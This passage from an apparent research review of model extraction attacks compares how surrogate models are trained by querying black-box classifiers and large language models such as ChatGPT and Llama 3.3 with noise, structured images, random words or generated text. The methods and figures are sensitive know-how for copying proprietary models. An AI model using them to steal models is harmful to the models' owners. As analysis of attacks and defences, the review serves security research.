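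Balancing the classes also takes many queries, because an attacker has to query the target with every image before discarding it. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, only 12 of 600,000 noise images were labeled as sneakers. At that rate, collecting 6,000 sneaker images would take about 300 million queries.

### Neighbouring pixels that agree

Roberts and colleagues also compared types of noise on MNIST, using 60,000 images and a shorter training run. When each pixel was drawn independently, the surrogate reached 11.7% with uniformly distributed greys, 68.8% with normally distributed values, 70.0% with values from the skewed Gumbel distribution, and 76.6% with black and white at equal probability. With noise from an Ising model, which makes neighbouring pixels tend to match, it reached 98.0%, a point below the target.

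The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. Each pixel $x_i$ is either +1 (white) or −1 (black), and the probability of a whole image is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{(i,j)}x_i x_j\Big)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A pair adds 1 to the sum if its pixels match and subtracts 1 if they differ, so images with many matching neighbours are more probable. (Roberts and colleagues print a minus sign before the sum, which would favour neighbours that differ. This is probably a slip.)

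The parameter β controls how strongly neighbouring pixels influence each other. At β = 0 the pixels are independent. At β = 0.3, a pixel with four white neighbours is white with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.4})$, or about 92%, and the image has irregular blotches. Above about 0.44, one colour tends to fill most of the image. Roberts and colleagues trained separate surrogates at ten values of β and found that 0.3 gave the highest accuracy on MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while notMNIST needed 0.8. The best β evidently depends on the target's task, and an attacker without data would have to guess it.

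The fair comparison for the Ising images is the 76.6% from independent black and white pixels, not the 11.7% from uniform greys, because high contrast alone made a large difference. The Ising set also mixed ten values of β, which made its images more varied, but a gain of 21 points is still good evidence that correlation between neighbouring pixels helps.

The figure for uniform noise is less reliable. Nayak and colleagues got 81.6% from uniform noise on the same digits. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% with only 20,000 images and hard labels. Differences in networks and training can therefore matter more on MNIST than the choice of noise, so a harder task is a better test of that choice.

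Vo and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10. They assumed the least access of any group here, with only hard labels and no real data. They built each image from noise at several scales. For a 32-by-32 image, they drew random colours on grids of 1 by 1, 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, enlarged every grid to full size and averaged them with random weights. The resulting images have both broad patches of colour and fine grain.

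A surrogate trained on 50,000 images of uniform noise reached 14.0% accuracy, and one trained on the same number of multi-scale noise images reached 73.3%. Rotating and warping the images added 2.4 points, and combining pairs of images along irregular, sharp-edged outlines added another 2.5, bringing accuracy to 78.2%. Multi-scale noise, which uses a simple rule to correlate pixels, closed nearly three quarters of the gap between uniform noise and the target's 95.2% accuracy.

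The full method also adjusts the images to make them more distinct from one another, using a preliminary surrogate as a guide, and then trains a final surrogate on that model's confidence vectors as well as the target's labels. These two steps raised accuracy to 83.4%. Vo and colleagues compared the full method with attacks that train a generator, and the strongest of those was DFHL-RS on every task in this table:

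| Target's task | Target | Uniform noise | DFHL-RS | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 14.0% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 2.7% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 66.1% | 0.8% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Imagenette, larger photographs in ten classes | 91.3% | 33.2% | 40.5% | 61.8% |
| Blood cells | 98.2% | 9.1% | 61.7% | 74.0% |

Images built by rule did better than the trained generator on four of these five tasks and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. They did much better on blood cells, which is useful evidence because a pretrained generator may model such images poorly.

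Every method in the comparison gets the same number of images, but possibly not the same number of queries. The full method changes its images after the target has labelled them, then queries the target again for new labels. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the published code for IDEAL, another attack Vo and colleagues ran, sends extra queries. The DFHL-RS result of 76.5% with 50,000 images is also suspicious, because the best attack in Rosenthal's comparison reached 26.0% with 250,000 queries. The gain from uniform to multi-scale noise is more trustworthy, because the two procedures differ only in their images.

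Vo and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image close by in the internal features of the CIFAR-10 target. Switching from uniform noise to structured images raised coverage from 0.00% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05% to 78.5% on photographs from Imagenette. Structured noise therefore produces many of the features that photographs produce, although its coverage of CIFAR-10, the target's own kind of data, remained low.

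### Leaves, fractals and shaders

Correlated noise has blotches but few definite objects. Dead Leaves images have more, because a program makes them by scattering overlapping shapes, such as circles, squares and triangles, each in one random colour. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) compared these images with independent-pixel noise and with pictures from 1,089 shaders, which are short graphics programs that draw textures and patterns. The shaders involve no machine learning, but people wrote them, presumably to make interesting pictures, so they may reflect some human knowledge of images.

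The surrogate received confidence vectors, and each set had 50,000 synthetic images. Frank and Davis used the target's predictions to choose images for a balanced set, and matched the noise to the average colours and contrast of the target's training data, which an attacker might not know. They got these accuracies:

| Target's task | Target's own training data | Shaders | Dead Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
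| Satellite images | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 22.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 67.1% | 56.9% | 28.0% | 5.4% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 86.8% | 72.6% | 42.2% | 3.4% |
| Models of aircraft | 89.6% | 69.2% | 40.7% | 1.1% |

Flat shapes worked almost as well as real data on the two easiest tasks, so a generator could have added little there. Texture and variety mattered more on the other tasks, and even the shaders fell well short of real data when there were many classes or the classes were closely related. On aircraft, ImageNet photographs from unrelated classes reached 83.9%, nearly 15 points more than the shaders.

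Realism alone did not guarantee success. Against the CIFAR-10 target, photographs of aircraft gave 11.4%, far less than noise, and photographs of food gave 93.2%, slightly less than shaders. The aircraft collection is small and its pictures are very similar, so the target put most of them in a few classes.

Frank and Davis found that successful sets tended to produce balanced predictions, but in their results balance did not fully explain accuracy. Against the aircraft target, the shader images produced more balanced predictions than the best set of unrelated photographs (85% of maximum entropy versus 81%) but much lower accuracy. When Frank and Davis deliberately unbalanced a set of 20,000 shader images for the CIFAR-10 target, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. They conclude that a good set also needs variety within each predicted class and information about the boundaries between classes.

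Shaders did worse against more modern targets pretrained on ImageNet. Against two such networks trained for CIFAR-10, they reached 87.0% and 83.3%, compared with about 97.6% for real data. On cat and dog breeds, they reached only 32.8% and 26.0%. Tripling the training length added more than seven points for one network on both tasks, so part of the shortfall came from slow learning.

Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, compared more types of image at a much larger scale. (The method has no connection with the similarly named IDEAL attack.) They trained one surrogate to imitate four large networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with these results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

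| Images used for imitation | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Fractals | 28.0% | 27.1% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Dead Leaves | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% |

Fractals, which are patterns that repeat at ever smaller scales, did little better than noise despite their structure. A thousand Dead Leaves images did 32 points better than a million fractals. So the kind of structure matters a lot, and which kind will work is not obvious in advance.

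Adding more images generated by fixed rules hardly helped the surrogate. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 1 million added about two points for Dead Leaves and more than ten for photographs, so the advantage of real images grew. Simple structure accounts for most of what the surrogate could learn from a few images, but real-world variety matters more as the number of images increases.

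Yavuz and colleagues assumed far more access than a black-box attacker has. Their surrogate copied the targets' internal features as well as their answers. They then trained a simple classifier on top of it using labelled photographs, which partly account for the 22.6% for Gaussian noise.

Adjusting the pixels of Dead Leaves images to make the targets' features more varied raised accuracy to 78.2% with a million images. The same adjustment raised accuracy with Gaussian noise from 22.6% to 77.3%. The adjustment requires gradients through the targets, so only the results for unadjusted images are relevant to black-box attacks.

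### One photograph and many alterations

The number of original images can understate the query budget. Frank and Davis trained for 400 rounds, and in each round they rotated, recoloured, distorted or blended the images anew. Every altered version required its own query to the target, so 50,000 images led to about 20 million queries, as many as DFME usually uses on CIFAR-10.

Without augmentation, the shaders' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.0% to 31.8%. Blending pairs of images, with no other augmentation, raised it to 92.2%. Frank and Davis found that real CIFAR-10 images depended on augmentation much less, reaching 87.3% without it. The shaders' excellent results therefore apply to structured images combined with heavy augmentation and many queries. An attacker limited to 50,000 queries might do much worse.

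In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained surrogates on images made from a single photograph. They cut the photograph into many overlapping pieces, rotated, skewed and recoloured them, and mixed pieces together during training. Each surrogate started from random weights and received the target's confidence vectors. The surrogates reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (target 95.4%), 73.8% on CIFAR-100 (target 78.1%) and 69.0% on ImageNet (target 69.5%). The ImageNet surrogate was much larger than its target, and one of the target's size reached 66.2%.

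A single photograph is real data, but it contains almost none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its contents still mattered. In a separate test with a smaller surrogate, Asano and Saeed changed only the starting image:

| Starting image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Telescope image of space | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City street | 93.1% | 64.9% |
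| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

Crowded, detailed pictures worked best, and the differences were much larger on ImageNet, the harder task. With the same pair of networks, pieces of the noise image gave 0.1% accuracy there, the same as guessing, while pieces of the city street eventually gave 66.2%.

Hard labels reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. The method therefore works much less well on a difficult task when the attacker sees only the top class. It must also have used a very large number of queries, because each newly mixed piece needs its own answer and the CIFAR surrogates trained for 1,000 rounds.

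With the same target, surrogate and length of training, pieces of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9% and pieces of the city photograph gave 45.6%. The single photograph did surprisingly well, but greater variety still helped. Asano and Saeed report that the city photograph worked better than the 1,000 photographs, but that comparison used different targets.

Augmentation also explains why the noise baselines for CIFAR-10 vary so much. Nayak and colleagues got 14.4% from plain noise, 47.5% from augmented noise and 67.4% from noise that was both augmented and balanced. Frank and Davis, and Asano and Saeed, also used heavy augmentation to get their 69% results. Warping a noise image blurs its pixels together, and pasting part of one image onto another creates an edge, so augmented noise is a kind of structured noise. Studies that treat it as pure randomness overstate how well independent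 pixels work.

### Noise inside the target

Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, found that a change inside the target could make plain Gaussian noise work well. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. A layer calculates both values from the current batch of images during training, but uses values stored from training in normal use.

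Suppose a feature averaged 5 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 1, but stays close to 2 on noise. If the layer normalizes with the stored training mean and standard deviation, 2 becomes −3. Many networks then set negative numbers to zero, so the feature is zero for every noise image. If the layer instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the noise batch, the normalized feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it varies from image to image and affects the network's output.

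Raikwar and Mishra switched the target's layers to values from the current batch and got these accuracies from Gaussian noise:

| Target's task | Real training data | Noise, stored values | Noise, current batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% | 45.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 13.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 1.2% | 65.7% |
| 101 kinds of food | 67.6% | 0.9% | 54.2% |

Ordinary noise again did better on SVHN than on the other tasks. In the last layers of the CIFAR-10 target, most features averaged close to zero on noise when the network used its stored values. This directly supports the hypothesis that noise leaves important features inactive. It also shows that independent pixels can carry a lot of information about a network's weights if the internal features stay within their usual range.

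A black-box attacker can't make this change, because the owner decides how the target processes its inputs. Changing only the surrogate doesn't help either, since Raikwar and Mishra's surrogates used current-batch values throughout, including in the runs that reached only 13.2% on CIFAR-10. At test time, those surrogates also need a large batch of real images, or a small sample to adjust their stored values. The method doesn't work on networks without batch normalisation.

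*The Knowledge Within* (2019) describes the same problem in the surrogate, whose normalisation layers adapt to noise during training and then fail on real inputs. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) avoids the problem another way, by copying a network a few layers at a time. Gaussian noise was good enough to copy these shallow pieces, but not the whole deep network at once. This method also requires access that a prediction service does not give, because it feeds noise directly to inner layers.

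### Random search with well-chosen shapes

Research on adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool the target, gives further evidence that the shape of random changes matters. But patterns that work in these attacks may not make good queries for extraction, which needs many varied answers rather than one wrong answer per image.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search with the target's class scores. At each step, the attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square, queries the target, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. The squares shrink as the search continues. The proposed changes are random, but unlike random input-space search, the attack uses the target's responses to guide the search.

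On an ImageNet classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries when it changed squares of pixels by a uniform colour. It needed 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each in a random direction, and 153 when it changed squares in which each pixel varied independently, so both the compact shape and the uniform colour helped. The attack also needed fewer queries than methods that estimate gradients or search a fixed grid. Across three classifiers, its closest competitor needed 1.8 to 3 times as many.

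Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters in a convolutional network's first layer. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. With a 3-by-3 filter and a budget of 36 changed pixels, a 6-by-6 square covers the whole filter in 16 positions, a 3-by-12 strip in 10, and a 2-by-18 strip in none. Scattered pixels almost never cover it. The attacker needs to know only that the target's filters are small, not what they detect.

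*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) used patterns from computer graphics instead of squares. Perlin noise, which film-makers use for natural-looking textures, blends random values smoothly between the points of a grid. Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches. Randomly chosen patterns of both kinds, added faintly to photographs, fooled ImageNet classifiers far more often than uniform noise of the same maximum strength. Some single patterns fooled a classifier on up to 90% of the images.

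When Co and colleagues used the target's outputs to choose the pattern, they needed fewer than ten queries on average per success, about a hundredth as many as earlier methods. The search is short because four settings, such as the width and direction of the stripes, determine the whole pattern, whereas an attacker who changes pixels individually has about 150,000 values to choose.

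## Experiments with random words, real sentences and generated text

Random words have more structure than random pixels because each word already has a meaning. The word "inspiration" can push a film-review classifier towards "positive" whatever surrounds it, whereas a single pixel gives an image classifier almost no information. As this would suggest, random queries work better on text than on images, although the attackers in the best-known experiments also had other help.

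### Random words against Wikipedia text

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked targets built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. To apply BERT to a task, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network, which means training it a little further on labelled examples. The attacker had none of the target's training data but started from the same public copy of BERT and fine-tuned it on the target's answers.

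The targets performed four tasks. In SST2, the target classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it determines whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a given question. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

For the random queries, Krishna and colleagues drew words from the vocabulary of Wikipedia and copied the lengths of real sentences or paragraphs. The other attacker used actual Wikipedia text. Both sent as many queries as the target had training examples, and the classifiers returned confidence vectors:

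| Task | Queries | Target | Wikipedia text | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 79.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | did not converge |

F1 measures the word overlap between the surrogate's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Agreement with the target showed similar gaps, such as 92.8% versus 94.9% on SST2 and 78.1 versus 86.6 F1 on SQuAD.

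Krishna and colleagues suggest that the surrogates did poorly on BoolQ because a yes or no carries too little information for such a complicated task, or because the target was too inaccurate to copy. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%, so even the Wikipedia surrogate had learned very little. Raising its accuracy to 72.7% took fifty times as many Wikipedia queries.

These gaps roughly measure how much an attacker gains from natural language on no particular topic, not what a generator contributes, because people wrote the Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia queries were also partly random. For SST2 and MNLI, the attacker replaced every word outside the 10,000 most common with a random common word, and the SQuAD questions were jumbled words in both versions of the attack. Restricting the vocabulary does not seem to have weakened the Wikipedia queries, at least on MNLI, where accuracy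 was slightly lower (76.0%) without the restriction.

The advantage of Wikipedia text depended heavily on the budget. In the next table, the budget is a multiple of the target's training set, and Wikipedia text comes first in each pair:

| Task | 0.1× | 0.2× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 89.6% / 75.9% | 90.6% / 87.5% | 91.4% / 90.1% | 91.4% / 90.1% |
| MNLI | 68.0% / 59.1% | 71.6% / 70.6% | 77.8% / 76.3% | 79.3% / 77.6% |
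| SQuAD (F1) | 72.4 / 60.6 | 79.6 / 68.5 | 86.1 / 79.1 | 89.4 / 85.8 |

On SQuAD the gap fell from 11.8 points at the smallest budget to 3.6 at the largest. About 876,000 random queries did almost as well as 88,000 Wikipedia queries. Natural text mainly reduced the number of queries an attacker needed, which matters much more to someone who pays for each query than to someone who can send millions.

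### Rules that relate one piece of text to another

MNLI and SQuAD each need two related pieces of text, which two independent strings of random words are not. Krishna and colleagues therefore used a special rule for each task with both kinds of query. For MNLI, they made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words at random. For SQuAD, they made the question by sampling between 5 and 15 words from the paragraph, putting a question word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

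These rules mattered far more on MNLI than the choice between random words and real sentences:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Other random words | 54.6% |
| Random words | Copy with three words replaced | 78.1% |
| Wikipedia sentence | Another Wikipedia sentence | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia sentence | Copy with three words replaced | 76.0% |

An attacker who sent pairs of unrelated but grammatical sentences would have done 24 points worse than one who sent random words and knew the rule. The random words in this table came from MNLI's vocabulary. With common Wikipedia words, which an attacker could certainly get, the rule gave 76.3%.

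The target's labels explain the difference. When the two sentences in a pair shared few words, the target almost always labeled the pair "neutral" or "contradiction", and when the second sentence was a shuffled copy of the first, it usually labeled the pair "entailment". Changing a few words produced a more even mix of labels, so each label carried more information.

SQuAD shows a similar effect, even though the questions always reused words from the paragraph. With words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the surrogate reached 52.8 F1. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency on Wikipedia, so that "the" and "of" appeared about as often as in real prose, raised this to 70.7. Adding a question word and a question mark raised it to 80.7. These queries are the text equivalent of structured noise, because a short program can generate them from a table of word frequencies alone.

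The rules also contain human knowledge about the tasks. Krishna and colleagues compared many rules by testing surrogates on real examples, so an attacker who has to guess which rule will work should expect a lower F1 than their 79.1.

### What the surrogate knew beforehand

To find out how much the attack owed to BERT, Krishna and colleagues trained a different surrogate, QANet, whose 1.3 million weights started at random. They gave it the BERT target's answers to SQuAD queries. In one version it also received GloVe vectors, which are ready-made numerical representations of individual words:

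| Queries | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 79.5 F1 | 70.3 F1 |
| Wikipedia text | 58.9 F1 | 54.0 F1 |
| Random words | 55.9 F1 | 43.2 F1 |

QANet could learn the task from real questions, so its size was not the main obstacle. But its score fell by 24 to 27 points when random words replaced real questions, compared with 11.5 points for BERT. Using Wikipedia text instead did not fix this. In the theory section's terms, pretraining had made much more of the information in the target's answers usable to BERT.

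The surrogate does not need the same pretraining as the target. XLNet, a language model with separate pretraining, copied the BERT target better than BERT did, with 80.9 F1 from random words and 89.2 from Wikipedia text. This is probably largely because XLNet is a stronger model in general. Matching helped somewhat when the surrogate was the smaller version of BERT, which scored 83.0 F1 with Wikipedia queries against a target of the same size and 81.2 against a larger one. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports even smaller differences for a classifier of news topics, with accuracies between 89.9% and 91.0% for all four pairings of large and small BERT. General knowledge of language therefore seems to matter more than shared weights.

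Pretraining may also explain why the SQuAD surrogate trained on random words agreed with the target more on real questions, which it had never seen (78.1 F1), than on fresh random queries of the kind it had trained on (50.5 F1). For the Wikipedia surrogate, the figures were 86.6 and 59.2. Covariate shift would lead us to expect the opposite. Both networks may have already processed real text in similar ways, so that the surrogate needed the queries only to learn the task. The details of the target's answers to nonsense may have been close to arbitrary, and so hard to copy.

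### Nonsense with a stable answer

Krishna and colleagues tested how arbitrary those answers were by training five SQuAD targets on the same data with different random seeds. Any two agreed at 90.4 F1 on new real questions, but at 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones. A target's answer to a nonsense question therefore depends in large part on chance during training.

They then sorted a large pool of queries by how well the five targets agreed on each one. Surrogates trained on the queries with the most agreement did much better than those trained on the same number of randomly picked queries, and those trained on the queries with the least agreement did worst. The differences were largest for small sets of queries.

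This is compatible with CaBaGE, the image attack that looks for inputs on which two surrogates disagree, because the two measures concern different things. When surrogates disagree, the attacker still has something to learn. If independently trained targets disagree, the answer probably reflects chance differences in one target's training more than the task, so learning it helps little with real questions. The ideal query would be one on which the surrogates disagree and all the targets agree. An attacker normally has only one target and cannot directly measure whether targets agree, so Krishna and colleagues suggest using agreement between surrogates instead. They did not test this, and it could conflict with the search for disagreement.

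People could make little sense of even the best queries. Three annotators answered twenty questions of each kind on which all five targets had agreed. Their answers exactly matched the targets' for 23% of the Wikipedia questions and 22% of the random ones, compared with 77% for ordinary SQuAD questions. They said they mostly looked for words shared by the question and the paragraph. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that a query can help train the surrogate even if people can't understand it.

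### Real sentences on the right topic

Random Wikipedia sentences can be poor queries when the attacker can send only a few hundred. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) attacked text classifiers that returned only hard labels. When they sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate speech detector, the ratio of one label to the other reached 30 to 1. With 191 queries, all ten surrogates scored exactly 50% accuracy, as they would if they gave the same answer to every input.

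Their own attack, MeaeQ, chooses sentences from Wikipedia and does not generate any. A pretrained model first judges whether each sentence fits a description such as "This is a movie review", and the attacker keeps those it rates at 95% or higher. The attacker then sorts these sentences into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget and sends the most central sentence from each. The target sees nothing until that last step, so the selection uses none of the budget. The smallest budgets gave these results:

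| Target's task | Queries | Agreement, random Wikipedia sentences | Agreement, MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 201 | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 360 | 75.9% | 81.9% |

The gain was smallest on news topics, perhaps because many Wikipedia sentences already read like news. Dai and colleagues also tried random words and report that they did not work well, but give no figures. This is compatible with the better results of Krishna and colleagues, because their smallest budget for SST2 was more than thirty times as large, and even with that budget random words were far behind.

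The same approach worked when the target was ChatGPT, instructed to label sentences as hateful or not. With about 1,500 queries, the best of ten surrogates agreed with ChatGPT on 85.4% of test sentences, compared with 59.8% when the queries were random Wikipedia sentences. Although ChatGPT is a general language model, this is still a classification task with two possible answers.

The topic of the queries matters less when the attacker sends more of them. He, Lyu and colleagues attacked a model that classified Yelp reviews with 95.6% accuracy. When they sent as many queries as the model had training examples, the surrogate reached 94.1% accuracy with Amazon reviews and 91.1% with news articles. With five times as many queries, it reached 95.0% and 93.1%.

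A language model can write about any topic on request, so an attacker with one does not need to search Wikipedia for the few sentences that sound like hate speech or film criticism. Generated text might therefore work better than the general Wikipedia text that Krishna and colleagues used, especially with small query budgets. MeaeQ makes this more plausible but does not test it, because all its queries are real sentences.

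### Text written by a language model

Ye and colleagues compared random words with unaltered text from GPT-4. The GPT-4 text did better by about 5 points on BBCNews and 10 on IMDB. Most other evidence on generated text comes from distillation, which allows more access to the target than a black-box attack does.

Distillation experiments do show that random text demands more of the surrogate than real text does. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (2020) reports results for surrogates with six and four BERT layers, copying a target with twelve:

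| Target's task | Six layers: original data / random text | Four layers: original data / random text |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 94.1% / 85.4% | 93.8% / 78.5% |
| Types of encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 99.3% / 93.9% | 99.3% / 77.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.0% / 77.1% | 85.9% / 67.6% |

Removing two layers lowered the surrogate's score by at most about a point with the original data, but by between 7 and 17 points with random text. The better results for random words elsewhere may therefore be partly due to the large surrogates that copied the targets.

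Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting to Distill*, replaced random text with sentences from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A smaller language model writes the first few words, which set the topic, and the pretrained GPT-2 continues from there, which keeps the text fluent. Adversarial training rewards the smaller model when the target assigns the finished text to a class with high probability and the surrogate does not yet do so. Ma and colleagues report that on some datasets the surrogate did as well as one trained on the original data. However, their surrogate started from the target's own weights, a large advantage that no black-box attacker has.

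In *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, He, Nassar and colleagues (2021) compared generated text with simpler ways of producing new examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the inputs of several language tasks and used it to generate forty times as many new ones. A large model labelled these, and a smaller model learned from them and the original examples. Averaged over the tasks, the smaller model scored 81.5 with ordinary distillation, 82.1 with extra examples made by substituting words, 82.9 with examples translated into German and back, and 84.3 with text from GPT-2. The large model scored 86.5. GPT-2's text helped more than word substitution or translation, but they did not test random words. GPT-2 had also been fine-tuned on real inputs from each task, which an attacker usually does not have.

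The generator also had to be pretrained. He, Nassar and colleagues call it "hopeless" to train GPT-2 from scratch on the text of a single task. An attacker would therefore struggle to produce fluent text without a generator pretrained on a large amount of text.

The same researchers also tested two ways of labelling generated text, which bears on how Ye and colleagues filtered their queries. In one, they asked GPT-2 for examples of a particular class and used the requested class as the label. On RTE, a small task similar to MNLI, this lowered accuracy from 78.8% without generated text to 74.4%. When a classifier relabelled the same kind of text, accuracy rose to 81.0%. In a check of 100 examples by hand, the requested label was correct for 72% and the classifier's label for 90%.

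This supports training on the target's answer when it contradicts the prompt, instead of discarding the example as Ye and colleagues did. The evidence is indirect, because the classifier was an earlier version of the model being trained, and newer generators probably follow instructions better than GPT-2 did.

### Targets that write their answers

A modern language model can reply with several paragraphs, which raises the limit on how much information one answer can reveal. If it chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, a reply of 1,536 tokens could carry up to 26,000 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a hard label from a ten-class target. The attacker also no longer depends on getting a balanced spread of classes. But the limit doesn't measure how much of the reply is new to the attacker or useful for training.

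Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked a translation system trained on TED talks by sending it text from the European Parliament. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The target scored 34.6, a surrogate trained on its translations of TED talks scored 34.4, and one trained on its translations of parliamentary text scored 33.9. Real sentences from the wrong domain therefore worked almost as well, but required three times as many queries. The experiments did not include nonsense text.

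*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six attacks, each with the same budget, on Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3. The surrogate began as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which could already follow instructions. The attacker saw only the text of the replies. Four of the attacks used the same collection of queries, of which 80% were prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and the rest were questions from public datasets. These four attacks differed mainly in how they trained the surrogate.

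QEDKS, one of the other two, builds its own queries. With a budget of 1,000, it expanded three initial questions into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-up questions. The closest comparison is SeqKD, which trains on replies to the real prompts in the ordinary way. Model Leeching puts prompts from the same collection into its own templates and keeps only the answer it extracts from each reply. Accuracy in the next table is an average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Similarity compares the surrogate's replies with the target's, using a score on which 1 means identical and values near zero mean that they are no more alike than unrelated texts:

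| Attack | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Similarity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (real prompts) | 60.7% / 61.1% / 60.5% | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.14 |
| QEDKS (constructed queries) | 59.9% / 59.1% / 57.7% | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Model Leeching (real prompts in templates) | 61.7% / 61.1% / 56.3% | 0.34 / 0.07 / −0.01 |

Real prompts did slightly better on accuracy and constructed queries on similarity, but the choice of queries may not explain these differences. QEDKS used ten times SeqKD's learning rate and made two passes over its data. At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD surrogate had begun to repeat itself, with repeats making up 46% of its four-token sequences instead of 12%, so its drop in similarity may come from a flaw in its training.

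Accuracy is an even weaker guide, because it did not improve with a hundred times as many queries. SeqKD processed 32 examples per weight adjustment, so with 100 queries it adjusted the surrogate's weights at most four times. A surrogate that scores 60.7% after so little training must have had nearly all of that ability beforehand. Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not list its score before the attack, which would have shown how much the attack added, if anything.

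The results for Model Leeching show why open-ended answers need more than one measure. With 1,000 queries, its surrogate was as accurate as SeqKD's, but its replies barely resembled the target's. Accuracy and agreement usually rise together for a classifier, but a surrogate language model can answer correctly without copying the target's style or reasoning, or imitate the style convincingly without answering much more accurately.

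None of the six attacks used random words. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) covers attacks that copy a model's abilities, recover its training data or steal its prompts. Although the field is no longer small, no study since 2025 appears to have sent random words and generated prompts to the same modern language model with equal budgets. Whether generated prompts have an advantage there, and how large it is, can only be inferred.

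The most relevant evidence may be an older experiment in which the target could decline to answer, because a chat model can also respond to random words by asking what the user meant. If it does so every time, the attacker will learn almost nothing from its long replies. Krishna and colleagues attacked a target trained on a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions had no answer. The target marked 97.2% of random queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries as unanswerable. On questions that did have an answer, the target scored 82.1 F1, the surrogate trained on Wikipedia text 67.6, and the one trained on random words 26.6. The two surrogates were 41 points apart, compared with 7 when the target always had to answer. An attacker could discard the refusals, but would then need about 36 random queries or about 5 Wikipedia queries for every usable answer, and a service could detect so many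 nonsense queries.

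## Experiments on reconstructing training data and inferring membership

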